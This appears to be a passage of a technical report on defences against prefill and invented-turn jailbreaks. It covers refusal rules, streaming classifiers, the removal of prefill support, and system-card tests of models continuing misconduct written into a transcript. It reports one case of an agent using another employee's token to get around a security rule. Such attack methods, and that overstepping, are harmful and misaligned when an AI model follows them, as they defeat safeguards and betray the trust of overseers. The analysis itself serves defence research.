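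The rule stopped 46.0% of harmless requests that the researchers put into the same formats as the attacks. A version that also required a warning sign before the first token reduced that share to 12.6%. The rule seems to react to the format of an attack more than to harm. Against GCG on the Qwen model, the timing of the drop predicted success barely better than chance (AUC 0.519), yet the rule cut attack success from 76.7% to 8.3%. It probably did so by stopping most answers in that format, harmful or not.

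Park and colleagues didn't test prefills, which would take up the first five tokens unless the software started counting after them. The rule needs almost no extra computation because the model calculates the scores anyway. But it needs scores for every word on the lists, and some interfaces return only the top 20 scores, so in practice the provider would have to run it.

### Filters that read the answer as it streams

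Commercial services often use separate classifiers to check the request and the answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs safety classifiers on requests and on responses as it generates them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). When a classifier flags a problem, the API returns a refusal. Customers can have another model answer instead.

In the Claude apps this switch is automatic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the request goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the app tells the user. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and help with building frontier AI systems. The switch works somewhat like a reset token, except that an outside classifier triggers it and a different model writes the new answer.

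Some text can appear before the classifier acts. A later version of Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) separates refusals that arrive before any output from those that arrive midway, because customers pay for the midway ones. The notes don't give a typical length for this partial output. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology. Cybersecurity was not one of them, which suggests that false positives are still more common there.

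A filter that checks more often stops harmful text sooner, but has more chances to stop a harmless answer by mistake. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability f, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks stops a harmless answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to an imaginary answer of 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens between checks | Harmless answers stopped if f = 0.1% | Harmless answers stopped if f = 1% | Harmful text shown before the next check |
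|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 33.1% | up to 25 tokens |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.6% | up to 100 tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | the whole answer |

Real checks are not independent, because each one reads mostly the same text as the one before, so the true rates would rise less steeply. A provider could also require two flags in a row. With checks every 25 tokens and f at 1%, this would cut false alarms from 33% to about 0.4% if the checks were independent, but it would show another 25 tokens before stopping. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a passage that wrongly triggers the filter once will often trigger it again.

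Repeated checks cause false alarms on ordinary material. When Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 alongside Gemma-2-9B, the filter flagged 13.2% of the model's answers to MMLU questions and 6.7% of its answers to a set of programming problems. Filters also have the least evidence at the start of an answer, when stopping it would do the most good. A provider can hold text back until it passes a check, as in the buffers Hu and colleagues tested, but users then wait longer.

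Checking only the prompt can block a request before the user sees any harmful text, but it can't catch harm that becomes clear only in the answer. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a trial feature that lets large organisations hold each prompt until their own security server approves it.

The system card also tests the same model against a different problem, instructions that an attacker hides in web pages. Mythos 5 followed the hidden instructions in 29.7% of attempts without extra safeguards and 6.5% with them. An updated set of safeguards cut this to zero across 129 scenarios. Anthropic developed the update in response to the earlier results, so the zero may partly reflect a close fit to the test. Even so, the figures show that software outside the model can make a large difference when the model itself is weak.

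### Removing prefills from the interface

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefills for skipping introductions, producing fixed data formats and keeping Claude in character during roleplay. The company dropped support for them with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the change applies to all models from Claude 4.6 onwards and to Claude Mythos Preview. The interface returns an error if a request ends with an unfinished answer for one of these models to continue.

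The guide's stated reason is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It doesn't mention safety. The table lists the uses of prefills that the guide describes and the alternatives it suggests.

| Former use | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a data format or a choice from fixed labels | A feature that makes the answer follow a set structure, or a tool that lists the permitted labels |
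| Skipping introductory phrases | An instruction to answer directly, with software to remove any that remain |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | Clear wording in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | Quoting the end of the old answer in the user's message and asking the model to continue |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Putting them in the user's message or supplying them through tools |

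Some customers used prefills to get past refusals for legitimate reasons, with the same technique that attackers use. The replacement for interrupted answers moves the old text into the user's message, which matters for commitment because the model then writes the first word of the new answer itself. Tsui found that models correct mistakes in a user's message much more readily than mistakes in their own answers, and the same might hold for harmful text. But Kim and colleagues' unfinished requests show that text in the user's message can also lead a model to write harmful text.

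The change also broke some software. *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes Claude 4.6 models failing partway through sessions in the coding tool Antigravity. The user who posted it suspected that the tool had left one of Claude's messages at the end of the conversation, which the interface treated as a prefill. The models were running on Google's cloud service, so the restriction also applies outside Anthropic's platform.

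Not every hosted model rejects prefills, however. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still lists as a current model, accepts them, though its successor, Haiku 5.5, can reject them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview also accepted prefills when Brůna and colleagues tested it.

For open-weight models, a rule in one company's interface changes nothing, because whoever runs the model can still write any opening.

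Customers can still invent earlier messages from Claude, because Anthropic blocks only a prefill at the end of the conversation. Someone could write a complete earlier turn in which Claude appears to have helped with a harmful task, then ask Claude to continue. The model writes its next answer from the first word, but the invented turn stays in its context.

Newer models limit some of this editing. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, returns an error if a customer changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. The check applies only when the conversation includes such reasoning, so it doesn't prevent a customer from sending an invented history that leaves it out.

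### How Claude continues misconduct in a transcript

Anthropic's system card of June 2026 reports tests of how Claude responds to invented turns. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic ran most of its behavioural tests on Mythos 5 and found it somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models.

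In these tests, an investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations. It can play the user, write the tested model's instructions and insert turns in that model's voice. Another model then scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Two different investigators worked through each of about 1,450 scenarios. When the investigator inserted full invented turns, Mythos 5 was not the weakest of the recent models, but it behaved worse than the strongest, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

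The published score covers complete invented turns. Anthropic considers unfinished turns, the kind of prefill most studies use, more powerful. Outside customers generally can't use unfinished turns on these models, so the score is closer to the actual risk through Anthropic's service.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue misconduct that the earlier text presented as its own initiative, which is a different failure from helping a user with a harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found this. Anthropic describes the tendency as neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

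For Mythos 5, Anthropic added 86 scenarios that began with real work sessions offering good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety research. Other scenarios asked the investigator to continue real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. Real sessions are better evidence than invented text, which a model may recognise as foreign. But the headline scores are averages over all scenarios, so they don't show how often the model carried on in these cases.

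One example in the card needed no inserted text. Mythos 5, working as a programming agent, found that a security rule blocked the tool it needed and came across another employee's access token. In its reasoning it called using the token "ethically questionable", wrote "Actually, wait", asked itself whether it should be doing this, and then went ahead. The phrase "Actually, wait" signals a correction, but none followed. Anthropic chose this single case to illustrate a problem, so it does not show how often such phrases fail to lead to a correction. It does show that a recent, highly capable model can recognise misconduct, pause and still carry on.

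### What outsiders can check

Anthropic can run tests that nobody else can, because it can switch off its safeguards, insert unfinished turns and read the model's activations. The card shows the results. An unfavourable result, such as the greater vulnerability to prefills, is more credible because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The UK institute's findings add independent support.

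The scores are useful for comparing Claude models with each other but not for judging how safe any of them is. Anthropic notes that the absolute values depend partly on which scenarios it chose. Both investigators and the judge were Anthropic's own models, and one investigator was Mythos 5. Results from the two investigators were generally similar, so a quirk of one is unlikely to explain the scores, but both could miss the same problems.

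The public can test only Fable 5, with its classifiers running. If it refuses to continue an invented turn, testers may not be able to tell how the model would have behaved without the classifiers. In a limited evaluation, Anthropic found Fable 5 generally less vulnerable to misuse than its other recent public models, but that result isn't specific to prefills.

Outsiders also can't find out why the vulnerability increased. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the assessment with access to many internal discussions. The review listed susceptibility to prefills among the new model's regressions. It also reported that staff had expected some regressions as a side effect of improving other things, and that the card doesn't explain those decisions. The review didn't specify whether susceptibility to prefills was one of the expected regressions. The result may also be out of date, since Anthropic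 released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

Anthropic is also retiring the hosted Claude models that outsiders can prefill. It retired Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues tested with Any-Depth Alignment, in June 2026 and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to follow on 30 November. Researchers can apply for continued access to retired models such as Sonnet 4. This would let them repeat the older experiments, but not run them on the models people now use.
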